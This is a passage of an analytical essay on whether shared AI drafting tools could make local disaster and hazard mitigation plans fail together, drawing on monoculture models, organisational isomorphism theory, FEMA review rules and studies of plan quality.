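Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in firms' estimates of those values had a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, the firms shared one estimate of each candidate. Under polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, and under ensemble monoculture, the firms shared the average of the polyculture's estimates. In one version, the firms took turns hiring one person each, and in the other, each firm had ten jobs and all made offers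 at the same time. They ran each simulation 1,000 times with various numbers of firms and scored the hires on a scale from the worst possible to the best possible. The ensemble did best in every case, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture further back.

But they doubt that anyone would build such an ensemble. Combining hiring managers' judgments would require asking every manager about every candidate, which is the work the algorithm was meant to avoid. Collecting an extra kind of data about each candidate, such as a personality test, may also not be worth the expense. Their simulations show that an ensemble could remove the disadvantage of monoculture, but firms would probably end up with something closer to ordinary monoculture.

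The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning over time. If everyone relies on the same information and picks whatever currently looks best, a good option that does badly at first by chance may never be tried again. Separate groups are less likely to all abandon it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a monoculture of this kind is more likely than a polyculture to misidentify the better of two options. In a simulation of repeated hiring with 100 candidates, 200 rounds and various numbers of firms, polyculture led to better hires over the whole period than ordinary monoculture, and the ensemble led to better hires than both.

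### What counts as too much agreement

Both sides of this debate compare monoculture with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the answer. Suppose two language models each answer 80% of a test's questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the questions, so a higher figure looks like evidence of monoculture. But differences in difficulty also make models agree more often, just as they make programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. If each model gets 95% right on an easy half of the test and 65% right on a hard half, they will agree on 72.5% of the questions, even if their errors are independent within each half.

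Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two collections of multiple-choice results that earlier researchers had used as evidence that language models agree too much. One collection covered 72 models and the other 451. When the reanalysis allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

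This does not prove that the models are independent, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of the "hard" questions right. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure where it is strongest. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, testing several, and investigating why the results differ.

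For disaster plans, the right baseline depends on the decision. A state official who wants to know how many counties might need rescuing at once should count all correlated failure, including failure in disasters that would defeat almost any plan. A county deciding whether to draft with a shared model should count only the correlation the model adds. Measuring this is harder for plans than for tests because plans are free-form text, and Jo and colleagues say it is still unclear what a suitable baseline for such text would be.

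### From hiring to planning

Only one firm can hire a given person, but every county can adopt the same evacuation procedure, and this difference affects almost all of these results. If counties never needed anything from each other, Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox would disappear, because the total value of the counties' plans would be the sum of their separate values, and a more accurate shared model would always increase it.

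Counties do compete for equipment, and something like the paradox still applies there. Suppose two hospitals each sign a contract with the local bus company they rank highest. If they use the same ranking, they choose the same company. In the hiring model, the second hospital would learn that the company was taken and call the next one on its list. But a bus company can sign both contracts, as companies did in Florida and Mississippi, and then nobody discovers the conflict until both hospitals have to evacuate. So a shared ranking could do more damage here than in hiring, where the second firm still hires someone.

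Peng and Garg's result mostly does not carry over to disaster planning. Polyculture works in their model because a good applicant needs only one firm to recognise them, so the market combines the firms' judgments without anyone planning it. Counties have no such mechanism. If one county's planner realises that the nursing home will need buses with lifts, nursing homes elsewhere do not benefit unless someone passes the idea on. Independent planning still makes it less likely that every county misses the same thing, but it doesn't make each county's plan any better.

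The finding that monoculture leaves the same number of people without jobs does not apply to plans, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs, and there is no fixed number of plans that must succeed. A shared draft can work everywhere or fail everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan's main answer to the objection about exclusion therefore does not apply either. If a shared model's drafts omit people who have no car, every county that relies on them may leave those people behind, and no rule guarantees that others will be evacuated in their place. Hedden and Raghavan accept this kind of limit, noting that monoculture probably would exclude more people from film awards, because every jury could choose the same actor. They leave fields such as medicine to future work.

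### Why the factor of two gives little comfort

Counties also rescue each other, unlike firms in the hiring models. Suppose three towns lie on one river, and any two of them can rescue the third, but one cannot rescue two. If two or more plans fail, all three towns suffer, because they share a hospital and a power station. A plan by a town's own planner fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. A draft from a shared model fails 5% of the time, and when it fails, it fails in every town that uses it.

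If all three towns write their own plans, two or more fail 2.8% of the time. If all three use the model, they all fail together 5% of the time. But no town can reduce that risk by dropping the model on its own, because the other two would still fail together 5% of the time, and its own plan would fail twice as often as the model's. So the towns could be stuck with a choice that is worse for the group, much like the two firms. The chance of a regional disaster is lowest, at 1.9%, when exactly one town uses the model.

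If a town with a working plan could instead avoid the consequences of its neighbours' failures, it would have a good reason to plan differently from them, and the trap would be weaker. How far the paradox applies to real counties therefore depends on how much they suffer when their neighbours' plans fail.

The bound of Kleinberg and colleagues compares totals of value gained, so it does not limit this loss. By that standard the towns do well, coping 95% of the time with the shared model and about 98% of the time in the best arrangement. But people judge disaster plans mainly by their failures, and the shared model fails more than two and a half times as often as the best arrangement. This ratio can grow without limit. If the towns' own plans failed 1% of the time and the shared draft 0.5%, sharing would make a regional disaster about 17 times as likely as separate planning would.

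The bound also excludes blind spots, the mistakes that matter most here, because they are systematic errors and the guarantee weakens as rankings become more biased. The bound might still be useful for exclusive resources, such as a contract that reserves particular buses for one hospital, because allocating them is much more like hiring.

### Will planners choose to be different?

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit monoculture, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm has missed. Raghavan (2024) makes the same case for text and images in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*. In the paper's model, people use the same generative tool and earn less when they produce the same thing. Stronger competition leads them to produce more varied content, though still less varied than would be best for everyone.

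Raghavan limits the model to markets that penalise similarity, and planning generally doesn't. A county does not lose its grant because its plan resembles its neighbour's. If anything, familiar text may pass review more easily. Scarce equipment is the exception. If a hospital's neighbours had all contracted with one bus company, it would gain by choosing another, but to know this it would need to see their contracts, or at least know that they were following the same advice.

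Language models may be bad at giving different answers from one another, even when rewarded for it. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city, and rewarded participants either for matching another participant of the same kind or for giving a different answer. When rewarded for matching, copies of the same language model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, they still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy of choosing something obscure, but the copies still often chose the same obscure answer.

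Pairing different language models or increasing the randomness of their output reduced the problem, but people were still better at giving different answers. Naming a city is very different from writing a flood plan, and a planner with local knowledge can override the model. Still, the experiment suggests that fifty planners who each ask the same model for "an unusual backup supplier" might get fewer different answers than they expect.

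### Pooling and learning

The ensemble argument applies quite well to planning. Suppose three towns' plans succeed or fail on one yes-or-no assumption, such as whether the bridge will stay open, and each town's planner gets it wrong 10% of the time. If the towns pool their planners' answers and all adopt the majority view, they will all be wrong 2.8% of the time, which is how often at least two of them would have been wrong separately. So the region is no worse off, and each town's own plan fails 2.8% of the time instead of 10%.

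Pooling may also be more practical here than in hiring. Combining old plans requires no new interviews, and FEMA's pilot had already gathered mitigation plans for communities to draw on. A planner could also ask several models the same question and compare the answers. But someone has to notice where the sources disagree and find out which is right, which takes time that small offices don't have. If the sources all share a mistake, combining them won't remove it. And a model trained on many old plans is not necessarily a useful ensemble, because it may reproduce the most common answer without showing the planner that the plans disagreed.

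The objection about learning is stronger for county planning than for hiring. Firms have to try less obvious candidates because others have taken the obvious ones. Nothing forces counties to try different flood defences or shelter arrangements, so they could all adopt the one that currently looks best and never find out whether another works better. Hedden and Raghavan's theorem about the two options assumes that everyone is free to choose the same thing in this way. But the theorem applies only over a long period, and a county might face a serious flood once in a generation. Counties would learn more slowly than the simulated firms under either system, although exercises could help. They also differ in terrain and budget, which may produce some useful unintended variety.

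The objection that human errors are also correlated is probably the most important one for planning. The theorems that favour polyculture compare a shared algorithm with people who judge independently, and the three towns' separate plans are safer only because their planners make independent mistakes. The risk that a shared model adds therefore depends on how similar the plans already were.

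## Why plans were already alike before AI

Two disaster plans can resemble each other because their writers face the same hazards or because they took their ideas from the same source. Sociologists use the term isomorphism for the process by which organisations in one field become alike. The best-known account, DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), argues that once organisations form a recognisable field, such as hospitals or county governments, managers who each try sensibly to improve their own organisation make them all more alike.

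### Three pressures towards similarity

Earlier theorists mostly explained similarity by efficiency. Organisations in the same surroundings find the same solutions, or the ones with bad solutions disappear. As *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) describes, DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations also need legitimacy, the general belief that they are doing what a proper organisation does, and change to get it. A county might adopt a practice because it reduces flood damage, or because people expect a well-run county to have it. In the second case, the practice can spread whether or not it works.

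DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures of this kind. Coercive pressure comes from an organisation that others depend on, usually the state. If a government gives grants only to applicants who use a certain accounting method, all the applicants will soon use it. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who can't tell what works tend to copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members have similar training and take the same ideas about good practice to each employer.

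DiMaggio and Powell also predicted that organisations would converge most when they depend on a single source of support, have vague goals, and cannot be sure which methods work. Disaster planning meets these conditions unusually well. Local governments depend on FEMA for mitigation grants, "resilience" is a vague goal, and a county may wait decades to find out whether its plan works. DiMaggio and Powell expected faster convergence, too, in fields with few visible alternatives to copy.

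Each pressure would spread a mistake differently, which matters for correlated failure. A gap in the rules can reach every county that follows them. A mistake that planners copy from a neighbour or a consultant reaches a cluster of counties, which may be small. A mistake learned in training can turn up anywhere, including in the office that reviews the plans.

### How a checklist shapes a plan

FEMA's approval rules are the main coercive pressure on hazard mitigation plans. FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Guide* (2022) groups the requirements into elements A to H. The first six cover the planning process, risk assessment, mitigation strategy, maintenance, updates and formal adoption. The last two cover dangerous dams and any extra state requirements. The guide uses "must" for conditions of approval and "should" for recommendations that planners can ignore.

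FEMA specifies what a community must do and document but not how, and it does not require any particular format. But reviewers use a form that turns each requirement into a question, with spaces for the page where the plan answers it and for "met" or "not met". FEMA encourages planners to use the same form as a checklist before they submit. A planner who wants quick approval will naturally give each question its own heading or table, so that the reviewer can find the answer.

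FEMA's completed *Local Mitigation Plan Review Tool* (2025) for Littleton, Massachusetts, records how the town revised its plan after FEMA declined to approve it in April 2025. Littleton is inland, but its plan gave no reason for leaving out tsunamis, coastal flooding and coastal erosion, so the town added an explanation under a table. The plan also had no actions against hail, ice storms, landslides or dam hazards. FEMA requires at least one action for every hazard in a plan's risk assessment, so the town added these to its tables. Six weeks after the refusal, FEMA found that it could approve the plan once the town adopted it.

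Some of FEMA's other requests were more useful. Littleton had to explain how it controls building on its floodplain and how it weighs a project's costs against its benefits. A checklist can catch an omission that the planner would never have noticed. But a sentence about why tsunamis don't threaten Littleton protects nobody, and thousands of other inland towns could use the same sentence.

Colorado's emergency management agency told FEMA that the rule requiring one action per hazard often produces long lists of actions that are infeasible or lack local support (FEMA, *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, 2025). The agency wanted communities to commit to a few effective actions instead. FEMA replied that it would consider the feedback for future policy.

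A checklist also protects only against the omissions its writers had in mind, and when they change it, they change it for every planner at once. The 2022 guide required planners to allow for climate change when estimating the probability of future hazards, and to describe how underserved and vulnerable people could take part in planning. In April 2025 FEMA dropped both requirements for every plan approved since 20 January 2025 (Jordan, 2025, *FEMA Waives Equity, Climate Requirements for Local Mitigation Plans*). Communities can still address both subjects, but a planner with little time has less reason to. In engineers' terms, the guide is a coupling factor, much like a shared model.

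FEMA would also have trouble noticing a gap that many plans share. According to its filing, it records each plan's approval status but does not keep the plans. FEMA estimates in the filing that state officials spend about 20 hours reviewing each plan, which is enough time to check one document against a list but probably not to compare it with forty others.

### Neighbours, consultants and shared training

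Once planners know which subjects to cover, many start from somebody else's document. FEMA requires them to record which existing plans and studies they reviewed and how they used them, and it gives the state's mitigation plan as one example. Consultants are the other big source of material. In its filing, FEMA estimates from past grants that contractors receive 78% of the money spent on a plan. An update costs about $113,000 on average, and communities produce roughly 560 a year.

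Feinberg's doctoral dissertation, *What factors influence the quality of hazard mitigation plans in Washington State?* (2019), looked at how these sources affected 34 plans from 36 of the state's 39 counties. County groups wrote 18 of the plans and consultants wrote 16. One consulting firm wrote eight and another wrote four, so two firms produced more than a third of the plans studied.

Feinberg surveyed 168 people who had worked on the plans, 34 of whom had helped write them. Of these writers, 31 had looked for information from state governments, 21 from other counties and 17 from consultants. Only eight said they had adopted strategies from another county. Those who named the counties they had consulted named only ones on their own side of the Cascade Mountains, where the hazards are similar. Five explained why they had borrowed a strategy. Feinberg classed three of these explanations as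 learning from what had worked elsewhere and two as copying what seemed normal.

This borrowing left little trace in the plans, so a reader would have concluded that Washington's counties rarely consulted each other. Feinberg had intended to test whether plans that cited another county's plan were of higher quality, but could not because only one county had cited a similar county's plan.

Feinberg then scored each plan's quality by checking it for 126 items, such as policies on flood-prone land and arrangements for carrying out the plan. Scores ranged from 35 to 54 out of 70. Plans that cited the state's mitigation plan scored about seven points higher, other things being equal, and counties with more federal planning grants also scored higher. So did counties whose peers had suffered larger losses in past disasters, but this evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.065). Together, these three factors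 explained about 39% of the variation in scores. A county's own past losses did not predict a better plan, and neither did its physical risk or a reference to FEMA's review checklist.

The finding that other counties' disasters matter more than a county's own is surprising and may not be reliable. Feinberg tested nine factors on only 33 plans. Past losses ranged from about $13 million in one county to $10 billion in Skamania County, where Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, so a single disaster could have distorted the results. Careful planners might also be more likely both to cite the state plan and to write a good plan, which could explain the link between the two.

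If the results are right, though, copying can make plans better. The state plan would be like the better shared draft in the example of the fifty counties, raising the average quality of the plans but making them depend on a common source. Feinberg did not measure whether the plans shared mistakes, so the study can't show how much harm that dependence does.

Training is a third common source. FEMA works with the federal Emergency Management Institute to offer courses on writing plans that meet its requirements, with versions for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The courses surely help new planners, but they also put one agency in charge of writing the rules, teaching people to follow them and approving the plans, so a mistake in its thinking could pass through every stage without being seen by anyone trained differently.

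### Plans that exist mainly on paper

Similar plans matter less if nobody follows them. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed that organisations often adopt a formal structure to satisfy outsiders while working as before, a practice called decoupling. This can be rational when outside demands conflict with each other or would make the work less efficient. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain that decoupling depends on other people trusting that the organisation does what it claims, so a decoupled organisation has a reason to avoid close inspection. A county could decouple by getting its plan approved to stay eligible for grants, then not opening it again for five years.

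The American sociologist Lee Clarke made a related argument about disaster plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating part of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and surviving a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of these events to know what would work, so the planners reasoned from events that were only superficially similar. These "fantasy documents", as Clarke called them, did more to reassure the public and regulators that experts had the danger under control than to guide anyone's response. He did not mean that the planners were lying. The argument also doesn't apply to plans that are tested often, such as the flood plan of a county that floods most springs.

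Shared drafts are somewhat less worrying if plans are decoupled from practice. If officials would ignore their plans in a flood, fifty identical plans are no more dangerous than fifty different ones, and how well the counties do will depend on their staff and equipment. But FEMA treats a plan as a written record of a planning process, and much of the benefit may come from that process. A planner who has to write about evacuation might phone the bus company. If a model can write a convincing section without that call, decoupling becomes easier, and the county may lose the only part of planning that was helping it.

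### Britain's influenza plans

Pandemic planning in the United Kingdom before 2020 shows that a whole country can share a blind spot without using AI. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. Influenza was a reasonable concern, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But officials had not prepared a system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly, and had paid too little attention to the economic and social effects of their response.

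The focus on influenza reached local plans by several routes. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, councils, emergency services and health bodies must assess local risks and plan for them. In England and Wales they do this together in local resilience forums, which draw on a national risk assessment that ranked pandemic influenza at or near the top. The 2011 strategy gave local planners figures to use, such as 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths across the country. In 2013 the Cabinet Office published guidance on pandemic influenza for local planners. A forum that followed all of this carefully would have had a detailed influenza plan and very little designed for a coronavirus.

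All three of DiMaggio and Powell's pressures seem to have contributed. The law required local bodies to plan, they had no recent experience of a severe pandemic to guide them, and the experts largely agreed. Hallett found that "groupthink" often undermined the scientific advice and that advisers had too little freedom to express dissent.

The strategy also had something in common with Clarke's fantasy documents. In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed the UK was one of the best-prepared countries in the world for a pandemic. But Hallett said in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's Statement* that the strategy had never been properly tested, and that the government neither applied nor adapted it when Covid-19 came.

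If even a few local forums had planned for a different virus, they might have noticed that the national testing system was missing and warned about it. More variety among local plans would not have solved everything, though. No council could have built a national testing system alone, and Hallett also blames poor public health, overstretched services and a confusing set of planning bodies.

### Copying or common circumstances?

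Critics of isomorphism theory point out that similar organisations may have similar problems. Two counties on the Pacific coast will both plan for tsunamis even if their planners have never heard of each other. Shared risks could also explain part of the Washington result, because a county whose peers have suffered large losses is probably in a dangerous area itself. Feinberg controlled for physical risk, but only with a single one-to-five score covering ten hazards. Schneiberg and Clemens point out more generally that rival explanations of why organisations conform can be hard to tell apart in the data.

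The theory is also vague about what should become similar. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that few studies have checked whether organisations in a field converge. Most assume they do and study how particular practices spread. The studies that have checked report mixed results. One found that American colleges' programmes became less alike as the field matured. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge (2009) found that British public organisations complied strongly with outside pressure but converged much less.

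The British result is especially relevant to disaster plans. Counties can all satisfy FEMA's checklist and still choose different projects, so the number of approved plans doesn't show how similar they are. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that convergence was more important than divergence.

The best evidence of copying is probably a shared feature that local conditions can't explain. Two inland counties may both prepare for floods because it is sensible, but if both plans have the same unusual mistake in their shelter figures, the figures probably have a common source. Shared mistakes like this are also the kind of similarity that causes correlated failure.

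### What a shared model does to each pressure

A model makes it much easier to satisfy the checklist. A planner can paste in FEMA's questions and the old plan, and ask for whatever is missing. A model could have written Littleton's paragraph on tsunamis in seconds. DHS called FEMA's pilot of such a tool a success, but according to FEMA's 2025 filing, the agency found gaps in the test version and never deployed it. DHS plans no further research on it, but planners can do much the same with an ordinary chatbot.

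When text takes this little effort to produce, a reviewer can learn less from it. A section on hail used to show that somebody had spent at least an hour thinking about hail. In the parts of the plan that FEMA deliberately leaves open, planners will delegate many decisions to the model. If the model makes those decisions the same way for everyone, its choices become a second set of guidance that no agency has published or reviewed.

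AI also changes copying, because the planner no longer knows whose work is being copied. Mitigation plans are public, so a general-purpose model was probably trained on many that FEMA had approved. A planner who borrows from a neighbouring county's plan can call its author, ask whether the idea worked, and judge whether the two counties are alike. A planner using a model can't do any of this. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy peers that seemed successful, whereas a language model tends to reproduce whatever was common in its training text.

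Hidden copying also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the consulting firm that wrote eight of Washington's plans finds an error in one, it knows which seven other counties to warn, but nobody has such a list for plans drafted with a chatbot. A tool that showed which existing plans each passage came from would solve part of this problem, though planners would have to check the sources.

The effect on professional training is less certain. Training gives planners common habits, but also the knowledge to question a draft. A part-time official who has never taken a planning course can use a model to produce professional-sounding text and may not see what is wrong with it. But a model is trained on far more than American planning manuals, so a planner who asks how Dutch or Japanese towns handle the same hazard could get ideas that no local colleague would have suggested.

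### Faster convergence or less variety?

One view is that rules, neighbours and consultants already made plans alike, and AI drafting only speeds this up. If so, plans from a shared model should be about as similar as plans from one consulting firm. They should be most alike in the sections that FEMA prescribes, and most of their mistakes should already appear in earlier plans. Even so, communities have to update their plans every five years, so if most planners used the same model, a new mistake could reach most of the country's plans within one cycle.

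The other view is that a shared model removes variety that the older pressures had left in place. Washington's 34 plans give a rough idea of how much. Only 6% or 7% of the 561 possible pairs of plans came from the same consulting firm. If three models had each drafted a third of the plans, about 31% of pairs would have come from the same model, and if one model had drafted them all, every pair would have. This comparison overstates the change, because plans by different authors already relied on the same federal rules and often the same state plan, and two drafts from one model may differ more than two plans from one firm.

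If this second view is right, plans should become more alike in the parts that FEMA leaves open, such as the choice of projects and the assumptions behind them. Plans from counties on opposite sides of the Cascades, or with different consultants, should start to resemble each other. Mistakes that no earlier plan contained should appear in many places within a few years. The gap between the best and worst plans would probably narrow as well, and this apparent progress might be partly real.

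Each view seems right for some plans. British pandemic planning already varied so little that a model could hardly have made it more uniform, and might even have prompted a local planner to ask about other viruses. American mitigation plans already have similar headings, but the wide range of scores in Washington suggests that their contents differ. The second view is therefore more plausible for the contents, where a mistake is more likely to hurt someone than in the headings.

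Researchers have a fairly simple way to test whether AI makes plans more alike, because counties update their plans every five years and most have an earlier edition that they wrote without AI. They could compare how much more alike plans became between editions in counties that used a model and in counties that didn't. They would need to ask the counties for both editions, because FEMA doesn't keep them.

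## What templates do to the quality of disaster plans

Washington's county plans scored higher when they cited the state's mitigation plan, so a shared source may make plans better as well as more alike. That might justify some loss of variety, depending especially on whether counties with higher-scoring plans lose less in a flood.

### How researchers score a plan

Researchers score a plan mostly by counting how many items it contains from a list of what a good plan should include. Two people read the plan separately and mark which items it has, then settle any disagreements by discussion.

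The items fall under headings that researchers call principles. Studies in the 1990s used three: a fact base describing the hazards and what they could damage, the goals, and the policies for reaching them. Later studies added more. *Assessing the Quality of Rural Hazard Mitigation Plans* (Salvesen, Horney and Nguyen, 2016) used seven, adding participation, coordination between organisations, implementation and monitoring. These additions mostly concern whether anybody will carry out the plan.

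Kim and Marcouiller (2017), in *Mitigating flood risk and enhancing community resilience to natural disasters*, scored the mitigation plans of 160 flood-prone counties in the Mississippi River basin by counting how many of 60 items each plan contained. On average, the plans had 81% of the items about facts and 79% of those about goals, but only a little over 60% of those about policies, coordination and implementation.

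Some studies use a finer scale. Frazier, Walker and colleagues (2013), in *Opportunities and constraints to hazard mitigation planning*, scored the plans of eight counties in western Washington. On many items, a plan got one point if it only suggested a measure, with words like "should", and two if it described the measure in full detail or made it mandatory, with words like "will" or "must". They scored the items that FEMA requires separately from the additional items that experts and local officials recommend.

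Kim and Marcouiller's results for single items show which things planners nearly always write about and which they nearly always skip:

| Item | Share of the 160 plans that had it |
|---|---|
| A goal of reducing property losses | 100% |
| Prohibiting development in hazardous areas | 100% |
| Warning signs in hazardous areas | 96% |
| Shelter locations and capacity, or numbers of displaced people | 61% |
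| A ranking of the hazards | 44% |
| Timelines for carrying out the policies | 30% |
| Public purchase of hazardous land | 12.5% |
| Telling property buyers about hazards | 4% |
| A goal of sharing the costs fairly | 0% |

Eleven of the 60 items appeared in at least 95% of the plans, and three appeared in fewer than 5%. Counties in 17 states adopted these plans between 2005 and 2014, so chatbots did not cause these similarities.

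Some of the shared gaps are probably harmless. Almost none of the plans mentioned grouping new houses on the safer part of a site, but a rural county where nobody is building has little use for that rule. However, seven in eight plans also didn't mention buying out property that floods repeatedly, a standard kind of mitigation, even though all of these counties had been through a federally declared flood disaster.

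### What a score leaves out

Researchers who score disaster plans check whether a plan contains an item, not whether the item is correct. A plan that lists a shelter's capacity earns the point even if the school it names closed five years ago. One of Kim and Marcouiller's items is coordination with other municipalities, so fifty counties that all rely on each other's pumps would each earn a point for that arrangement, even though it would fail if they all needed the pumps at once.

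Studies of plan quality usually give every item on their checklists the same weight. On Kim and Marcouiller's list, a county gets the same credit for putting up warning signs as for buying out the houses in the floodplain. The lists also vary widely. When Kim and Marcouiller compared theirs with five earlier ones, the number of items on the fact base alone ranged from 8 to 106, so a plan that scores 60% in one study might score much higher or lower in another.

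Kim and Marcouiller report Cronbach's alpha values of 0.60 to 0.79 for their five principles. This statistic measures whether the items under each principle tend to rise and fall together. It does not show how often the two readers agreed before they talked, so the reliability of the coding is hard to judge.

For correlated failure, the biggest gap is that researchers score each plan separately. Two identical plans get the same average score as two equally good but different plans, so the average doesn't show whether plans share mistakes. A set of plans could improve on every measure while becoming more likely to fail together, as in the earlier example of the shared draft.

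Templates may also raise scores almost automatically. Frazier and colleagues built their list partly from the form that FEMA's reviewers used, so a planner whose template is based on that form will naturally cover the same items. A chatbot could do the same, and could even change every "should" to "will", so higher scores would be weak evidence that planners had thought harder about floods.

### Do mandates raise the minimum?

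The best argument for mandates and standard formats is that many communities would otherwise have no plan. According to *State Mandate Influences on FEMA‐Approved Hazard‐Mitigation Plans*, Berke and colleagues noted in 1996 that mandates let local governments write plans they would not have written otherwise, gave them better information about hazards, and encouraged them to include mitigation in their comprehensive plans, which guide a community's long-term development. Kim and Marcouiller cite two other studies from the 1990s in which state mandates improved local plans.

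Jackman and Beruvides (2013), in *Local hazard mitigation plans*, estimated that 67% of the country's local governments had no approved plan three years after the original deadline, despite a federal mandate with grant money attached. The share varied greatly between states, but it didn't follow wealth or exposure to hazards. About 92% of the approved plans came from groups of governments planning together, so most communities that had a plan got it by sharing a document. A small town that doesn't use a shared draft may end up with no plan.

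It is less clear that plans get better once they exist. In *Is Time on Our Side?* (2023), Lyles, Wu and colleagues compared two generations of plans from the same 84 jurisdictions, adopted in the late 2000s and the mid-2010s. They concluded that local planning under the Disaster Mitigation Act falls far short of its potential. In *Study shows little improvement in mandated disaster plans, despite required updates* (2023), Krings reports that the jurisdictions were in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, which face similar hazards but have different state planning rules. According to Krings, Lyles and colleagues scored the plans on public engagement, integration with other plans, land use policies and policies for protecting property, and found that overall quality was mediocre in both generations.

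Public engagement was the only area that improved notably. Integration improved modestly, and land use and property protection showed no marked improvement. Federal requirements could explain this pattern, since FEMA requires communities to document how they involved the public but, as Lyles told Krings, doesn't require the kind of land use planning that the country needs. Politics could also explain it, because keeping houses off a floodplain costs developers money, while another public meeting draws little opposition. The study can't separate these explanations, and it has no comparison group of communities without a mandate.

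Lyles and colleagues also suggest that plans cluster just above the minimum that keeps a community eligible for federal money. Lyles compared the plans to homework that could teach students a lot, though most students do only enough to pass.

Other studies have found similar results. Frazier and colleagues found that the eight counties they studied earned 59% to 88% of the points for items FEMA requires, but only 18% to 46% for those it recommends. In *Evaluating the quality of state hazard mitigation plans*, Habets, Jackson and colleagues scored the risk assessments of all fifty states and found that most met a majority of FEMA's requirements, while fewer went beyond them. Pew's *What Is a Resilience Plan and Why Are More Governments Adopting Them* (2026) cites an Urban Institute study which found that state plans often serve more to summarize activities and satisfy the federal rules than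 to set out a strategy.

Communities have little reason to do more than the minimum. Frazier and colleagues cite an estimate that each dollar spent on mitigation produces about four dollars of benefits, but note that the savings go to the federal government. Officials told them that politicians can lose votes by restricting building in hazard zones, and that a big drainage project can take longer than their term in office.

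A required minimum can still be useful. Lewis County, the lowest scorer in Frazier and colleagues' study, earned 59% of the required points and only 18% of the recommended ones. Its planners included so little optional material that the checklist is probably responsible for much of what their plan contains. A template or a model's draft could improve the plan of a county like this. In Thurston County, which scored highest with 88% of the required points and 46% of the recommended ones, the same draft might replace better work by the county's own staff.

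### Consultants and copied text

The study by Frazier and colleagues gives only limited support to the usual complaint about templates, that general text displaces local facts. They raise the complaint as background, warning that copied plans and plans from outside consultants may be too fixed and may not reflect local hazards.

Of the eight counties, four were mostly urban and four mostly rural. In three counties, staff wrote the plan themselves. In four, staff and outsiders wrote it together, and in one rural county consultants wrote all of it. The average scores, out of 293, were:

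| | Urban counties | Rural counties |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff wrote the plan** | 150 | 117 |
| **Staff and outsiders wrote it together** | 121 | 99 |
| **Consultants wrote it** | no such plan | 93 |

The plans that staff wrote did better in both urban and rural counties, as the complaint predicts. But the evidence against consultants is a single plan, which earned 32% of the points. Lewis County's plan, a joint effort, scored lower, at 27%. Counties also don't choose consultants at random. A county with experienced planners and good data can write its own plan, and would probably have a better plan whoever wrote it. Urban counties had more of both, and Frazier and colleagues think this accounts for much of the difference between urban and rural scores.

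To separate the consultant's influence from the effect of the county's resources, researchers would have to compare communities with similar resources. Lyles, Pennel and Riley (2024) took up the question in a comparative case study of how communities in an inland region vary in the use and influence of consultants, the quality of planning, and the networks of people who do it.

Frazier and colleagues point out that rural counties without the expertise to write a disaster plan also tend to lack the expertise to evaluate one that a consultant has written for them, and that such a plan may go unused. Officials in these counties would also have to evaluate any plan drafted by a language model.

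The gaps in the 160 plans that Kim and Marcouiller studied offer some indirect evidence about whether templates displace local content. Nearly all the plans described where hazards could strike, which a planner can often take from federal maps and databases. Fewer than half ranked the hazards, and only 30% gave timelines. To write these parts, somebody has to decide what matters most in the county and when to act on it. Templates can't supply those decisions, but the gaps don't prove that templates are the cause, since reluctant politicians would produce the same gaps.

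### Do better plans reduce losses?

Kim and Marcouiller then compared each county's plan scores with its flood losses per person between 2000 and 2009, controlling for income, education, housing, rainfall, levees and dams. They concluded that better plans reduce losses.

The figures in their paper support this only weakly. Dividing an estimated effect by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, gives a rough check on whether the result could be due to chance. The ratio should be about 1.65 or more for significance at the 10% level, the least strict that the paper uses. It was 2.6 for coordination but only about 0.4 for the fact base and for goals, although the paper marks both of those effects as significant. The estimate for policies was in the direction of higher losses. When Kim and Marcouiller used a single total score in another model, the ratio was again about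 0.4. Either the printed standard errors or the marks of significance must be wrong. If the standard errors are right, only coordination had a clear effect, and only in one of the models. The coordination score also rests on four items, one of which every plan had.

The timing is an even bigger problem, because the losses date from 2000 to 2009 and the counties adopted their plans between 2005 and 2014. Many of the floods therefore came before the plans that were supposed to reduce the damage. Kim and Marcouiller acknowledge that counties may write better plans after a flood, and recommend that future research look at the order of events. If floods do prompt better plans, badly damaged places would tend to have good plans, which could hide a real benefit, so the study doesn't show that plan quality is useless either.

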